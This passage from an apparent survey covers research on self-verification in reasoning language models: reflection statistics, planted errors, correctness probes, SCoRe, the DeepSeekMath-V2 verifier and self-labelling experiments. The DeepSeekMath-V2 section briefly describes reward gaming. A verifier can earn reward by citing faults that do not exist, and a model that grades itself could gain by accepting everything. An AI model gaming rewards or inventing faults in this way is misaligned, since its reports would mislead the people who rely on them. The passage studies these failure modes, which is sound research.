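| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 61.5% | 64.4% | 8% | 15% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 62.3% | 65.1% | 7% | 17% |
| Qwen3-8B | 81.2% | 84.7% | 19% | 29% |
| R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 79.8% | 81.4% | 8% | 25% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 79.3% | 82.4% | 15% | 21% |
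| Magistral-Small | 82.0% | 85.0% | 17% | 41% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 89.1% | 90.6% | 14% | 30% |

The effect of reflection varied more between benchmarks than the averages show. Reflection added between 3.4 and 8.6 points on Olympiad Bench, but its effect on the 2024 AIME problems ranged from −1.2 to +2.1 points. On the easier MATH problems, it raised DeepSeek-R1-0528's score by 3.2 points, from 95.2% to 98.4%, which cut the model's errors by two-thirds.

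*Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) reports less encouraging results. When DeepSeek-R1 checked its work after giving an answer, it corrected only five failed answers, all by changing the format.

### Training on reflective text

Longer chains of thought tend to go with higher accuracy, which is puzzling if reflection rarely changes an answer. Kang and colleagues looked for an explanation in training. They took solutions by DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-8B in which the right answer appeared more than six times, and made six training sets by cutting the solutions after the first through sixth candidate answers. The model that had written each solution then finished it from the cut. They trimmed each set to 28 million tokens, so the set with the most reflection covered about half as many problems as the set with the least.

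They then trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on each set. With Qwen3-8B's solutions, training on the set cut at the sixth answer gave 4.05 points higher accuracy than training on the set cut at the first. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 of those points and later corrections for 0.3. With DeepSeek-R1's solutions, the improvement was 3.8 points, of which corrections contributed 1.15, or almost a third. Better first answers accounted for most of the improvement in both cases.

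One possible explanation is that the models had learned to check more before giving a first answer. The amount of text before that answer hardly changed, which is evidence against this explanation, though text of the same length could contain better checks. Kang and colleagues suggest instead that reflective solutions expose a model to several ways to solve the same problem.

Reinforcement learning had a similar effect. In two models compared before and after this training, first-answer accuracy rose by 7.7 and 4.6 points, while the contribution of reflection grew by only 0.1 and 0.3 points.

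More examples of successful correction did not help either. In another test, the share of training solutions that contained a correction ranged from none to all. After a wrong answer, the trained models' next answer was right between 3.6% and 5.9% of the time, and this rate did not rise as the share grew.

### Whether confirmation counts as checking

The low share of corrective reflections is only weak evidence that reflection isn't checking. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 problems right at first and reflects five times on every problem. If it repairs half of its 20 wrong answers, accuracy rises from 80% to 90%, yet only 10 of its 500 reflections, or 2%, are corrective. Most reflections follow a right answer, which a check can at best confirm.

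A better test is whether reflection changes wrong answers more often than right ones. By the formula for revision, Qwen3-8B's accuracy could rise only if reflection was more than 4.3 times as likely to fix a wrong answer as to make a right one wrong. For DeepSeek-R1-0528, the ratio had to exceed about 8. Both models improved, so both must have distinguished right answers from wrong ones fairly well. The 2023 models in the self-correction experiments mostly failed this test, since revision lowered their accuracy.

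Part of the improvement may be measurement error. If the program that looks for candidate answers mistakes an intermediate result for an answer, the model appears to correct a wrong answer when it was only partway through the problem. Human annotators accepted about 94% of a sample of 426 candidates, but the other 6% could matter when the whole gain is only a few points.

Kang and colleagues also tried stopping Qwen3-8B at its first candidate answer. This saved 29.9% of the tokens but lowered accuracy from 84.7% to 80.9%, increasing the number of wrong answers by about a quarter. The detector was trained on similar labels, so it may have stopped some solutions too early. Adding a second program that predicted which questions needed more reflection reduced the accuracy loss to 2.9 points and the token saving to 24.5%.

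Removing only selected reflections seems to reduce accuracy less. *Efficient Reasoning Through Suppression of Self-Affirmation Reflections in Large Reasoning Models* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2025) studies reflections that only affirm what the model has already written. At the start of these reflections, the model's probability was often split between reflecting and moving on, so words such as "Wait" had a lower probability than at the start of other reflections. Setting that probability to zero whenever it was already low shortened the output of five models by 8.4% to 18.7%, with almost no loss of accuracy. The classifier used to label reflections for this analysis agreed with human annotation only 80.6% of the time, but the intervention didn't depend on its labels.

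Counting only what follows the first answer also leaves out earlier checks. If a model writes "60 − 12 = 42. Wait, 48" and then divides by 6, its first candidate answer is 8, and the correction counts as part of reaching it. Qwen3-8B gave an average of 6.9 candidate answers per solution on MATH but 3.7 on the harder 2025 AIME problems. Kang and colleagues conclude that models reflect more on easy problems, but their definition excludes checks made before any answer appears, and a hard problem has more intermediate results to check at that stage.

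Other definitions of reflection include checks made before the first answer. *Revisiting Anthropomorphic Reflection Markers in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) has a separate category for checks on intermediate results before the final answer. *FoE* (2026), whose full title calls a reasoning model's first solution its best, marks every passage of explicit self-checking, including those inside the first solution. If many useful checks happen inside the first solution, a good first answer is partly a result of reflection.

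*Reflective Confidence* (2025) tested a check in the middle of reasoning. When a model's confidence dropped, the method prompted it to reflect, and 65.8% of those solutions ended in a right answer, compared with 35.4% when the model instead went back to the last sentence and tried again. Overall accuracy was 83.3% with reflection and 76.7% with the retry. These figures match 25 and 23 right answers out of 30, so the difference in accuracy may come from only two problems.

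### Errors planted in the reasoning

Experimenters can also insert an error partway through a chain of thought and see whether the model recovers. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) tested nine open reasoning models. They cut each model's own correct solutions at five points and inserted a wrong step, a false fact, random characters or other material. The model then continued the solution eight times, and they counted it as having recovered if at least five of the continuations reached the right answer.

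Recovery was nearly perfect in most cases. Even after five wrong steps in a row, with some reasoning between them, the two strongest models stayed above 99%. But recovering from a single wrong step made the chain of thought 9% to 32% longer for eight of the models, and about five times as long for Phi-4-reasoning-plus.

Expressions of doubt seem to help the model recover from interruptions. About 15% of sentences in ordinary reasoning expressed doubt about what came before, and the share jumped after an interruption, then returned to normal within about five sentences. When another model paraphrased the reasoning without adding any error, the share fell to about 7% and the reasoning model continued in the same confident style. Paraphrasing lowered accuracy more consistently than any other change, which suggests that doubt helps even when nothing has gone wrong. But paraphrasing could also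 have removed other features of the text that help the model.

Recovery depended much more on which model continued the solution than on which had started it. QwQ-32B recovered in 99.3% of cases when continuing its own reasoning and 97.1% when continuing that of a 1.5-billion-parameter model. The smaller model recovered in 65.3% of cases with its own reasoning and 67.1% with QwQ-32B's. In this experiment, switching models while keeping the context helped only when the new model was stronger.

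Reasoning models are also better than their predecessors at locating errors. On the five tasks that Tyen and colleagues used, OpenAI's o3 found 64% to 92% of mistakes, depending on the task, whereas GPT-4 found about half overall. Long reasoning seems to help more on some tasks than others. The reasoning version of Qwen3-30B scored 76.8% on logical deduction, compared with 57.2% for the ordinary version, but the two were almost level on arithmetic. *When Does In-Context Search Help?* (2026) reports a smaller test with one planted error, in which an ordinary Qwen3 model with 4 billion weights often identified the first wrong step but sometimes chose a later one.

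These results probably overstate the models' ability, because Von Recum and colleagues used only problems that all the models had already solved, and another model wrote the errors. They also cite *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?* (2025), which found that models struggled to recover from misleading text at the start of their reasoning, but they object that the text didn't come from the model's own chain of thought.

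Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, found that models can recover from an error without visibly correcting it. They placed an arithmetic error such as "3 + 4 = 6" at the start of the reasoning, then compared the reasoning's conclusion with the model's final answer. On GSM8K problems, three R1-Distill models corrected the error in their reasoning less than 6% of the time, but in 55% to 78% of cases they gave the right answer even though their reasoning ended in a wrong result. Qwen3-4B corrected the error in its reasoning in 42.7% of cases and gave the right answer despite a wrong result in its reasoning in 20.1%.

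Phan and colleagues call this a hidden critique ability. The effect persisted when the question was hidden from the model at the answer stage, and also on new problems that the model couldn't have memorised. A simpler explanation is still possible. The answer usually repeats the working, and a model that writes "3 + 4 =" again will probably put 7, whether or not it noticed the earlier 6.

The four models also recovered much less often from their own errors than from planted ones. When their reasoning on ordinary GSM8K problems reached a wrong conclusion, they gave a right answer only 5% to 11% of the time. Tsui found a similar difference.

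### Reading correctness from a model's activations

A model's activations might contain information about correctness that doesn't appear in its text. To look for it, researchers train a probe, a small classifier that takes activations as input and predicts some property of the text. In the simplest case, the activations form a list of numbers *e*, and the probe learns a weight for each number. With *w* for the weights, *b* for a constant and σ for a function that converts any number into a probability, the prediction is

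$$p = \sigma(w \cdot e + b)$$

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, applied this to reasoning models. (This is not the Zhang who worked on generative verifiers.) They split chains of thought at phrases such as "wait" and "double-check", and had Gemini 2.0 Flash compare the intermediate answer in each part with the answer key. They then trained probes on the activations at the last token of each part to predict whether its answer was correct.

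A probe that accepts every answer will be right 80% of the time if 80% of the answers are right, so the table compares each probe's accuracy with a baseline that always gives the more common verdict. The baselines follow from the precision and recall that Zhang and colleagues report, and are approximate because of rounding.

| Reasoning model | Test problems | Always the more common verdict | Probe |
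|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | GSM8K | 71% | 77% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | MATH | 70% | 80% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | AIME 2025 | 88% | 85% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | KnowLogic (logic puzzles) | 55% | 62% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | MATH | 79% | 89% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | AIME 2025 | 53% | 91% |

Most of the probes beat the baseline, but often by less than their accuracy suggests. The best result, on AIME, comes from only 104 intermediate answers to 25 problems. For QwQ-32B on GSM8K, the probe reached 83% accuracy by accepting nearly every answer.

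The probabilities were fairly well calibrated, meaning that about 80% of the answers a probe gave a probability of 0.8 were right. The average gap between predicted and actual rates ranged from 1 to 14 percentage points. For R1-Distill-Llama-8B, probes transferred well between GSM8K and MATH. But a probe trained on GSM8K had an AUROC of only 0.56 on logic puzzles, barely better than chance, so it hadn't learned a general sign of correctness.

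Zhang and colleagues then used a probe to decide when R1-Distill-Llama-8B should stop reasoning. On MATH, stopping at the first answer that the probe rated above 0.85 saved about 24% of the tokens and lowered accuracy from 88.6% to 88.2%. At a similar length, stopping after a fixed number of answers gave 82.5% accuracy, compared with 87.4% for the probe with a threshold of 0.8. They conclude that reasoning models encode whether an answer is correct but don't make full use of this information.

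A probe can't establish that conclusion on its own, because it is itself a separate verifier with its own weights, trained on an answer key. Its design is close to that of Cobbe and colleagues' outcome reward model, except that the language model's weights stay fixed. A successful probe shows that a second system can predict correctness from the generator's activations, but not that the generator uses the same information or could use it without more training.

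The information may not be about the answer itself, either. Activations probably also reflect how hard a problem is, so a probe could do well by accepting answers to easy problems and rejecting answers to hard ones. Ranking right and wrong answers to the same problem would be a stricter test. Another useful control would be a probe on a different model that reads the same text. If that worked equally well, any capable model could get the information from the text, and the generator would have no special access to it.

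### Components that carry out a check

To show that a model uses some information, researchers have to change the relevant part of the model and see whether its behaviour changes. Lee and colleagues did this with their CountDown model. Because the model wrote in a fixed format, they could easily find where it checked its work, just before it wrote "this works" or "not". A probe at that point was usually over 90% accurate, and adding the probe's direction to the activations could make the model write "this works" when it had failed, or "not" when it had succeeded.

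Lee and colleagues then looked for the components responsible. An attention head is a part of the model that brings information from earlier tokens to the current one. Of the model's 576 heads, 33 attended substantially to the target number when the model reached a correct result. With those 33 switched off, the model almost always failed to recognise correct solutions and kept searching. Switching off just three of them was enough to cause this failure. As controls, they ran the same test with random sets of 3 and 33 heads.

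This is better evidence than a probe's accuracy that the model checks its answer, but the check is very simple. The prompt contains the target, so the model only has to compare two numbers. The apple problem has no target to compare with 42 or 48. The main test also covered only correct solutions, so it showed that the model needs the heads to accept a right answer but didn't measure how well they reject wrong ones.

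Lee and colleagues don't claim to have found the whole circuit, and switching off other sets of heads also disabled checking. Switching off the 33 heads had much the same effect in the original Qwen model, before reinforcement learning, but switching off the set of three had less effect there. Lee and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning strengthened a mechanism that already existed. In R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a general reasoning model, they had to switch off 351 of 1,920 heads, and even then the model usually rejected a correct solution at first and later corrected itself.

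Phan and colleagues extended this approach to general reasoning models in 2026. They averaged the activations from answers that had silently recovered from a planted error, subtracted the average for ordinary answers, and called the difference a critique vector. Probes could tell the two groups apart almost perfectly, with an AUROC of at least 0.996. The probes distinguished answers that followed faulty reasoning from answers that followed sound reasoning, but the final answers in both groups were right, so this doesn't show that the probes could detect wrong answers.

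Adding the vector to the activations raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy on GSM8K problems with planted errors from 77% to nearly 90%, and subtracting it lowered accuracy to just above 50%. Adding the vector also raised the model's score on a test of locating errors in other solutions from 52% to 56%. The effect on ordinary problems was much smaller. Qwen3-4B's accuracy on MATH fell from 93.0% to 92.8%, and R1-Distill-Qwen-14B's rose from 94.2% to 95.6%. Phan and colleagues suggest that a vector derived from simple arithmetic slips does little to correct errors caused by missing knowledge, and that adding it at every step can make a model revise correct reasoning.

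## Training one model to generate and verify

Most of the models in these experiments were trained to produce correct answers but not to judge them. Their weakness at checking their own work could come from this lack of training rather than from a limit on what a single model can do. Since 2024, several groups have tested this by training one model to do both.

### Training a model to revise

Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, trained Google's Gemini models to revise their own answers. Their method, SCoRe, gives a model two attempts at each problem. Before the second attempt, the model is told that there might be an error and asked to correct it, even if the first attempt was right. Rewards during training are based on an answer key, but the model has no key when it is in use, so this is intrinsic self-correction.

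Simpler kinds of training didn't work well. These are the results for Gemini 1.5 Flash on 500 MATH problems, with the last two columns as shares of all problems:

| Training | First answer right | Second answer right | Right answers spoiled | Wrong answers fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% | 15.8% | 4.6% |
| Successful revisions | 55.4% | 41.2% | 19.6% | 5.4% |
| Wrong solutions paired with right ones | 52.4% | 54.2% | 3.6% | 5.4% |
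| The same, plus pairs of right solutions | 55.0% | 55.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Reinforcement learning on single answers | 61.8% | 59.4% | – | – |
| SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | 1.4% | 5.8% |

A model trained only on successful revisions kept changing right answers. The model in the fourth row, whose training examples also included pairs of right solutions, stopped correcting anything. Kumar and colleagues call this "behaviour collapse", and ordinary reinforcement learning over two attempts caused it too. On the training problems, a model can earn full reward either by learning to fix its mistakes or by giving its best answer first and repeating it.

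SCoRe works against the collapse in two stages. In the first, it rewards only the second answer and penalises the model for departing from its original first answers, so the model can't succeed just by answering better the first time. In the second stage it rewards both answers and adds a bonus of

$$\alpha\,(r_2 - r_1)$$

where *r*<sub>1</sub> and *r*<sub>2</sub> are 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and α is ideally greater than 1. If α is 2, fixing a wrong answer earns an extra 2 points, spoiling a right one costs 2, and repeating an answer earns nothing extra. Without the first stage, the improvement from revision fell from 4.4 points to 2.2. Without the bonus, it fell to 2.6.

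On MATH, the model mainly learned to leave right answers alone. Revision lowered the original model's accuracy by 11.2 points and raised the trained model's by 4.4. Spoiling fewer right answers accounts for 14.4 points of that 15.6-point difference. The share of right answers spoiled (*b* in the formula for revision) fell from about 30% to 2%, while the share of wrong answers fixed (*c*) rose from about 10% to 14.5%. On programming problems, where revision raised accuracy from 52.4% to 64.6%, the model also fixed many more of its mistakes.

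A model that had the same kind of training as SCoRe but answered only once was right on 61.8% of MATH problems. Learning to revise therefore added 2.6 points, but it required a second answer to every problem. The second answer still seems to be a good use of computation. With 32 answers per problem and a majority vote, drawing 32 fresh solutions improved accuracy by 7.4 points, while drawing 16 and revising each one improved it by 10.5.

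### A verifier trained on expert scores

SCoRe depends on answers that a program can check, which proofs lack. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek aimed to train one model to write proofs in ordinary mathematical language and judge them without a reference solution. Models trained on final answers were poor at this and often accepted proofs with obvious flaws.

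An existing DeepSeek model wrote proofs for 17,503 competition problems from the website Art of Problem Solving, and mathematical experts scored a sample of the proofs. They gave 1 to a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 to a sound proof with minor errors or missing details, and 0 to a proof with a fatal error or a serious gap.

A verifier then learned to reproduce the scores through reinforcement learning. For each proof, it wrote an analysis of any faults and gave a score *s*′. If the expert's score was *s*, and the analysis followed the required format, the reward was

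$$1 - |s' - s|$$

This reward depends only on the score, so a verifier can earn it while reporting a fault that doesn't exist. Suppose the proof is the apple solution in which 60 − 12 becomes 42. A verifier that scores it 0 because "4 × 15 is not 60" earns the full reward, even though that step is correct. The invented fault would do no harm in best-of-N selection, but in revision it would lead the generator to try to fix a correct step.

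To close the loophole, Shao and colleagues trained a meta-verifier, a model that checks whether the faults reported in the verifier's analysis exist and whether they justify the score. Experts graded a set of analyses to provide its training labels. The team then multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's grade, so the verifier was no longer rewarded for giving a right score with false reasons. They also trained the verifier on the meta-verification examples, and the resulting model could do both jobs.

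Meta-verification raised the average grade of the verifier's analyses from 0.85 to 0.96, while the accuracy of its scores stayed the same. Because the meta-verifier supplied both the reward and the grades, some of the increase may come from the verifier learning to write analyses that the meta-verifier grades highly, rather than from better analyses.

### Rewarding an honest self-assessment

The proof generator started from the verifier's weights and trained with the verifier's scores as its reward. It could improve a proof when given the faults the verifier had found. But when Shao and colleagues asked a generator to write a proof and assess it in the same response, it tended to rate the proof as correct even when the dedicated verifier easily found flaws. They give no figures for this and don't say whether that generator had started from the verifier's weights. If it had, the ability to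 judge proofs was in its weights but didn't carry over to proofs it had just written.

They responded by making the self-assessment part of the task. The generator wrote a proof, followed by an analysis and a score in the same format as the verifier's. For a response in the right format, the reward was

$$R = 0.76\,s + 0.24\,\big(1 - |s' - s|\big)\,m$$

Here *s* is the verifier's score for the proof, *s*′ is the generator's own score, and *m* is the meta-verification grade for the generator's analysis. If the analysis is sound, so that *m* is 1, the rewards are:

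| Verifier's score | Generator's own score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (wrong) | 1 | 0 |
| 0 (wrong) | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0.5 (minor errors) | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 (minor errors) | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 1 (right) | 0 | 0.76 |
| 1 (right) | 1 | 1 |

When a proof is wrong, the generator always earns a higher reward for admitting it than for claiming the proof is right, but a correct proof earns much more than either. The generator therefore does best by looking for errors, fixing what it can before it finishes, and admitting the errors that remain.

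The reward doesn't encourage the generator to express uncertainty. Suppose the verifier will score a proof 1 with probability *p* and 0 otherwise. Claiming 1 earns the generator an average self-assessment reward of 0.24*p*, claiming 0 earns 0.24(1 − *p*), and claiming 0.5 always earns 0.12. The best policy is to claim 1 whenever *p* is above a half, so the generator gives itself the same score whether the proof has a 55% or a 99% chance of receiving a 1 from the verifier.

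The reward also depends on the verifier's score, which may be wrong. If the verifier misses a flaw and scores a bad proof 1, the generator earns the full reward for giving the same score and at most 0.88 for reporting even minor errors. The generator therefore has no incentive to be stricter than the verifier, and may learn the verifier's systematic errors along with its standards.

### One model in both roles

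As the generator improved, its mistakes became harder to find, and the verifier needed new training examples. Having experts score these was slow, so Shao and colleagues first gave the experts several machine-written analyses of each proof to review, and then automated the scoring. The verifier analysed each proof many times, and meta-verification checked every analysis that reported a fault. If enough analyses with the lowest score passed this check, the proof received that score. If no reported fault was confirmed, it received a 1. The remaining proofs were discarded or sent to experts.

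This pipeline replaced human scoring in the last two rounds of training. Shao and colleagues report that its labels agreed well with expert judgement, without saying how well. The method relies on the verifier finding each flaw at least occasionally. If it finds a flaw in 5% of analyses, 64 independent analyses have a 96% chance of finding it at least once. But if the verifier never finds the flaw, the proof gets a 1 no matter how many analyses are run, and the next verifier is trained to score the flawed proof as correct.

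From the second training round on, the verifier started from a model that could both generate and verify proofs. The final generator could also verify, so the same model wrote and checked the proofs for competition problems. For each problem, it wrote 64 proofs and analysed each one 64 times, for a total of 4,096 analyses before the first revision. It then took the 64 proofs with the best average scores, paired each with eight of its analyses, favouring those in which it had found faults, and wrote a new proof from each pairing of a proof and an analysis. It repeated this for up to 16 rounds, or until a proof passed all 64 checks.

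### Competition results

Human experts graded some of the results, and the system's own verifier graded the rest.

| Test | Grader | Result |
|---|---|---|
| International Mathematical Olympiad 2025 | Experts | 5 of 6 problems solved, 83.3% of the points |
| China Mathematical Olympiad 2024 | Experts | 4 of 6 solved and partial credit on another, 73.8% |
| Putnam 2024 (undergraduate) | Experts | 11 of 12 solved, 118 of 120 points |
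| IMO-ProofBench, 60 problems | Experts | Ahead of Gemini Deep Think on the basic half, competitive on the advanced half |
| 91 problems at the level of China's high-school league | Own verifier | Ahead of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all five subjects |
| IMO Shortlist 2024, 31 problems | Own verifier | Scores rose as the model made more revisions |

The olympiad results are at gold-medal level, and the best human score in that Putnam competition was 90. These grades are good evidence that the system can write proofs, but the 2024 problems had been public for about a year, so their solutions may have been in the training data. On IMO-ProofBench, DeepSeek's experts graded only DeepSeek's model, and the other models' scores came from an earlier paper.

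The last two rows of the table are weaker evidence because the DeepSeek generator was trained to score well with this verifier, and GPT-5 and Gemini weren't. Any flaw that the verifier habitually misses would raise the DeepSeek model's score more than theirs. On the shortlist problems, the proofs that the model rated highest among its 32 attempts scored well above its average proof, which suggests that its self-assessments were informative. But those scores came from the same verifier whose scores the model had been trained to predict when assessing its own proofs.

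The expert grades give some independent evidence about self-verification. The system's proofs for the problems it fully solved had passed all 64 checks, and on the others it usually identified the real faults. But it left only four of 24 problems unsolved or incomplete across the three competitions, which is too few to estimate a false positive rate. Shao and colleagues also don't compare the system with a version that kept a separate verifier to the end, or with one that never learned to assess itself. The results therefore show that a single model can generate and verify proofs very well, but not that it does so as well as two separate models.

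### Training on verdicts alone

In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, the model learned both to generate and to verify, so it is hard to tell what one skill contributed to the other. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) separated the two skills in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* by training one copy of a model only to solve mathematics problems and another copy only to judge its own solutions.

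The second copy still had to write solutions to judge, eight for each problem. A program labeled each solution right or wrong by comparing its answer with a key. Chen and colleagues dropped problems on which all eight were wrong, and chose equal numbers of right and wrong solutions so that the model couldn't do well by always giving the same verdict. The model then judged the solutions and earned a reward for each verdict that matched the label, but none for solving a problem.

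They trained Qwen2.5 models of three sizes for 1,000 steps and tested them on six mathematics benchmarks. The table gives average accuracy and the average number of tokens per solution.

| Model size | Accuracy, trained to solve | Accuracy, trained to judge | Tokens, trained to solve | Tokens, trained to judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 20.2% | 21.7% | 1,604 | 1,227 |
| 3B | 28.5% | 29.5% | 3,273 | 1,936 |
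| 7B | 38.9% | 38.4% | 4,458 | 1,152 |

Training the models to judge made them about as good at solving problems as training them to solve problems did, and their solutions were much shorter. This result is less impressive for the smallest model, because training it to solve problems had achieved little. On four of the benchmarks, its average accuracy with majority voting was about 23% before and after that training, and about 25% after training to judge.

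Chen and colleagues think that a model trained to judge notices its errors as it reasons and uses fewer tokens on reflections that only confirm an answer. They planted mistakes in partial solutions to 1,545 problems, and the 7B model trained to judge recovered more often than the one trained to solve. Models usually handle planted mistakes better than their own, so this result supports their view only indirectly. The models may instead have judged answers by solving the problem again and comparing results, as verifiers often did in *Variation in Verification*. If so, rewarding correct verdicts would also reward correct solving.

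To see whether the skill extended to another model's work, they had each model judge solutions by DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. These are the shares of correct verdicts:

| Model size | Before training | Trained to solve | Trained to judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% |
| 3B | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% |
| 7B | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% |

Training on verdicts helped at every model size. Chen and colleagues conclude that learning to solve problems doesn't make a model better at verifying, but for the 7B model that training helped almost as much as training on verdicts. The percentages are also hard to interpret without knowing how many of the solutions were right. In Kang and colleagues' study of reflection, the same DeepSeek model was right 64% of the time on a different set of mathematics benchmarks. If it did as well here, a verifier that accepted everything would score 64%,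 about as high as two of the three trained verifiers.

A more practical test is whether a model's verdicts improve its own final answers, and training the 1.5B model to judge made its verdicts slightly useful for this. When it added them to a majority vote, accuracy rose by 1.2 points on the MATH problems and 1.4 on an olympiad benchmark, and didn't change on a third. Accuracy also rose by 3.4 points on AIME 2025, but that is only one more right answer out of 30. Verdicts from the untrained model and the one trained to solve mostly made no difference or lowered accuracy, by 3.6 and 2.2 points respectively on the third benchmark.

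Chen and colleagues also combined the two kinds of training. Alternating between them gave average accuracies of 22.7%, 29.4% and 40.3% for the three sizes, all higher than with training on solutions alone. Rewarding both in the same training step gave 21.1%, 28.5% and 37.2%, which for the 7B model was worse than training on solutions alone.

The form of the verification task matters too. *V1* reports that a model reasons better when trained both to solve problems and to compare pairs of its own solutions than when trained only to solve, or to solve and score solutions one at a time. *Unified Generation and Self-Verification for Vision-Language Models via Advantage Decoupled Preference Optimization* (2026) has one model answer questions about images and then score its answers, with separate training signals for the two tasks. Separate signals may therefore help even when both tasks share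 the same weights.

### Training on a model's own verdicts

Chen and colleagues used an answer key to mark every verdict. In *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning*, Qi, Baby and colleagues (2026) instead gave a model problems without answers and trained it on solutions it had marked right or wrong itself. They then compared the result with training on true labels.

Their main test was Knights and Knaves, a puzzle in which knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie. Suppose Ann says "Bob is a knave" and Bob says "We are both knights". If Bob were a knight, Ann would be one too, but her statement would be false. So Bob is a knave and Ann is a knight. Puzzles with more people are harder because the number of possible answers grows from four with two people to 256 with eight.

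The model wrote eight solutions to each puzzle and judged each solution 16 times. A solution counted as right if at least a set share of its verdicts, such as 60%, were favourable, and as wrong if at least that share were unfavourable. Training then made the solutions judged right more probable relative to those judged wrong. In the two-stage version, the model trained first on puzzles with two or three people and then on puzzles with four or five. The table gives the accuracy of Gemma 3 4B on puzzles with two to eight people.

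| Labels in the first stage | Labels in the second stage | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No training | No training | 31.0% |
| Own verdicts | No second stage | 40.7% |
| True labels | No second stage | 46.6% |
| Own verdicts | Own verdicts | 44.8% |
| True labels | Own verdicts | 48.0% |
| Own verdicts | True labels | 53.3% |
| True labels | True labels | 53.3% |

The model's own verdicts produced 62% of the improvement that true labels did, both after one stage and after two. True labels mattered most on the harder puzzles. A model that used its own verdicts on the easy puzzles and true labels on the harder ones did as well as a model that used true labels throughout, while a model that did the reverse scored five points lower. These results slightly favour the model's own verdicts, because the table shows only the best of several thresholds for them.

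Repeating the process on the easy puzzles brought diminishing returns. Accuracy rose to 43.3% after a second round and 44.1% after a third, still below the 46.6% from one round with true labels. The model also didn't learn to solve many new problems. With 32 attempts at each puzzle, it found a right answer 78.0% of the time before training and 78.8% after three rounds. This fits the sharpening account, in which self-training makes a model more likely to give answers it could already find. Qi and colleagues don't report the same figure for training on true labels, so it isn't clear whether true labels would have expanded the range of problems the model could solve.

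Other models gained much less from training on their own verdicts. Qwen2.5 7B rose from 17.3% to 19.4%, compared with 30.6% when it trained on true labels. Gemma 3 1B rose from 7.8% to 8.4% at the best threshold and got worse at the other three, but it reached 12.5% with true labels.

Gemma 3 12B is the main exception. It rose from 47.5% to 52.8% after a version of the training in which it criticised and revised its solutions, compared with 53.6% for true labels, a difference small enough to be chance. However, the true labels were used to sort unrevised solutions. Without revision, the model's own verdicts brought it to 51.1%, and Qi and colleagues don't report a result for revision with true labels. The exception may therefore be due to revision as much as to the quality of the model's verdicts.

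Poor verdicts explain much of the gap. Given 100 puzzle solutions, Gemma 3 4B accepted 26 of the 50 right ones and 21 of the 50 wrong ones. By the filtering formula, these verdicts multiply the odds of a right answer by only 1.24. After one round of training on its own verdicts, the model accepted 31 right solutions and 9 wrong ones, which raises the multiplier to 3.4. So a model can become a better verifier without outside labels, at least on small puzzles like those it trained on.

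Better instructions might have narrowed the gap. On a sample of 60 puzzles, Gemma 3 4B reached 53% accuracy with the verification prompt written for Knights and Knaves and 60% with a general-purpose prompt. Gemma 3 27B's accuracy ranged from 68% with the puzzle-specific prompt to 90% with the best general one. The main puzzle experiments appear to have used the puzzle-specific prompt, so they may understate what self-labelling can achieve.

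The improvements on ordinary mathematics were small. After training on 20,000 examples labelled with its own verdicts, Gemma 3 4B gained 1.6 points on the MATH problems and 2.9 on word problems with tables, and lost 0.2 on GSM8K. Qi and colleagues describe a gap between training on the model's own labels and training on true labels here as well, but they had no true-label result to compare against because many of the training problems had no checkable answers.

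### What remains separate

A model's weakness as its own checker is thus at least partly a lack of training. But a system that uses one set of weights can still keep checking separate in other ways:

| System | Source of the training labels | Judge during training | Check at answer time |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCoRe | Answer key or program tests | A program | Second turn of the same conversation |
| *DeepSeekMath-V2* | Experts, later the trained verifier | A trained verifier | Same response, and separate calls |
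| *Learning to Self-Verify* | Answer key | A program | Separate calls |
| Knights and Knaves, own verdicts | The model itself | The same model with another prompt | None |

The labels seem to matter most. Qi and colleagues kept the model and the puzzles the same but changed the labels, and true labels gave better results in nearly every case. The success of Chen and colleagues is consistent with this, because they used an answer key to determine which of their model's verdicts to reward. *DeepSeekMath-V2* comes closer to a closed loop in its last two rounds, but by then its verifier had learned from expert scores.

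Keeping the verifier separate from the generator during training also helps. If a model's only reward were its own verdict, and training changed both how it wrote and how it judged, it could most easily increase its reward by accepting everything. Shao and colleagues avoid this by training the verifier first and then using its scores to train the generator. The generator's assessment of its own proof earns a reward only if it agrees with the verifier's.

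*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes training a later DeepSeek model to judge its own responses, without a second model, on tasks that simple rules can't check. Reinforcement learning improves its judging along with its writing. Written marking criteria and a small set of human annotations replace a conventional reward model, so people still supply a standard from outside the model. DeepSeek claims that this arrangement makes the scores highly robust.

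When one model does both jobs, only the context can separate generation from verification at answer time. The *DeepSeekMath-V2* model can assess a proof in the same response that contains it, but in the competitions it relied on thousands of separate calls that included only the problem, the proof and the marking instructions. These calls gave it a fresh context and many more chances to find a flaw. Shao and colleagues don't compare them with the same number of self-assessments written in the original context, so the benefit could come from either. None of these projects has compared one model trained in both roles with a generator and verifier trained separately on the same labels, using the same amount of computation.

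## Whether self-monitoring needs a distinct meta-level

A model that writes a proof in one call and judges it in another uses the same weights for both jobs. One can describe this as a single process monitoring itself, or as one process monitoring another. Psychologists who study metacognition disagree about which description fits people.

### One level, two levels or a tower

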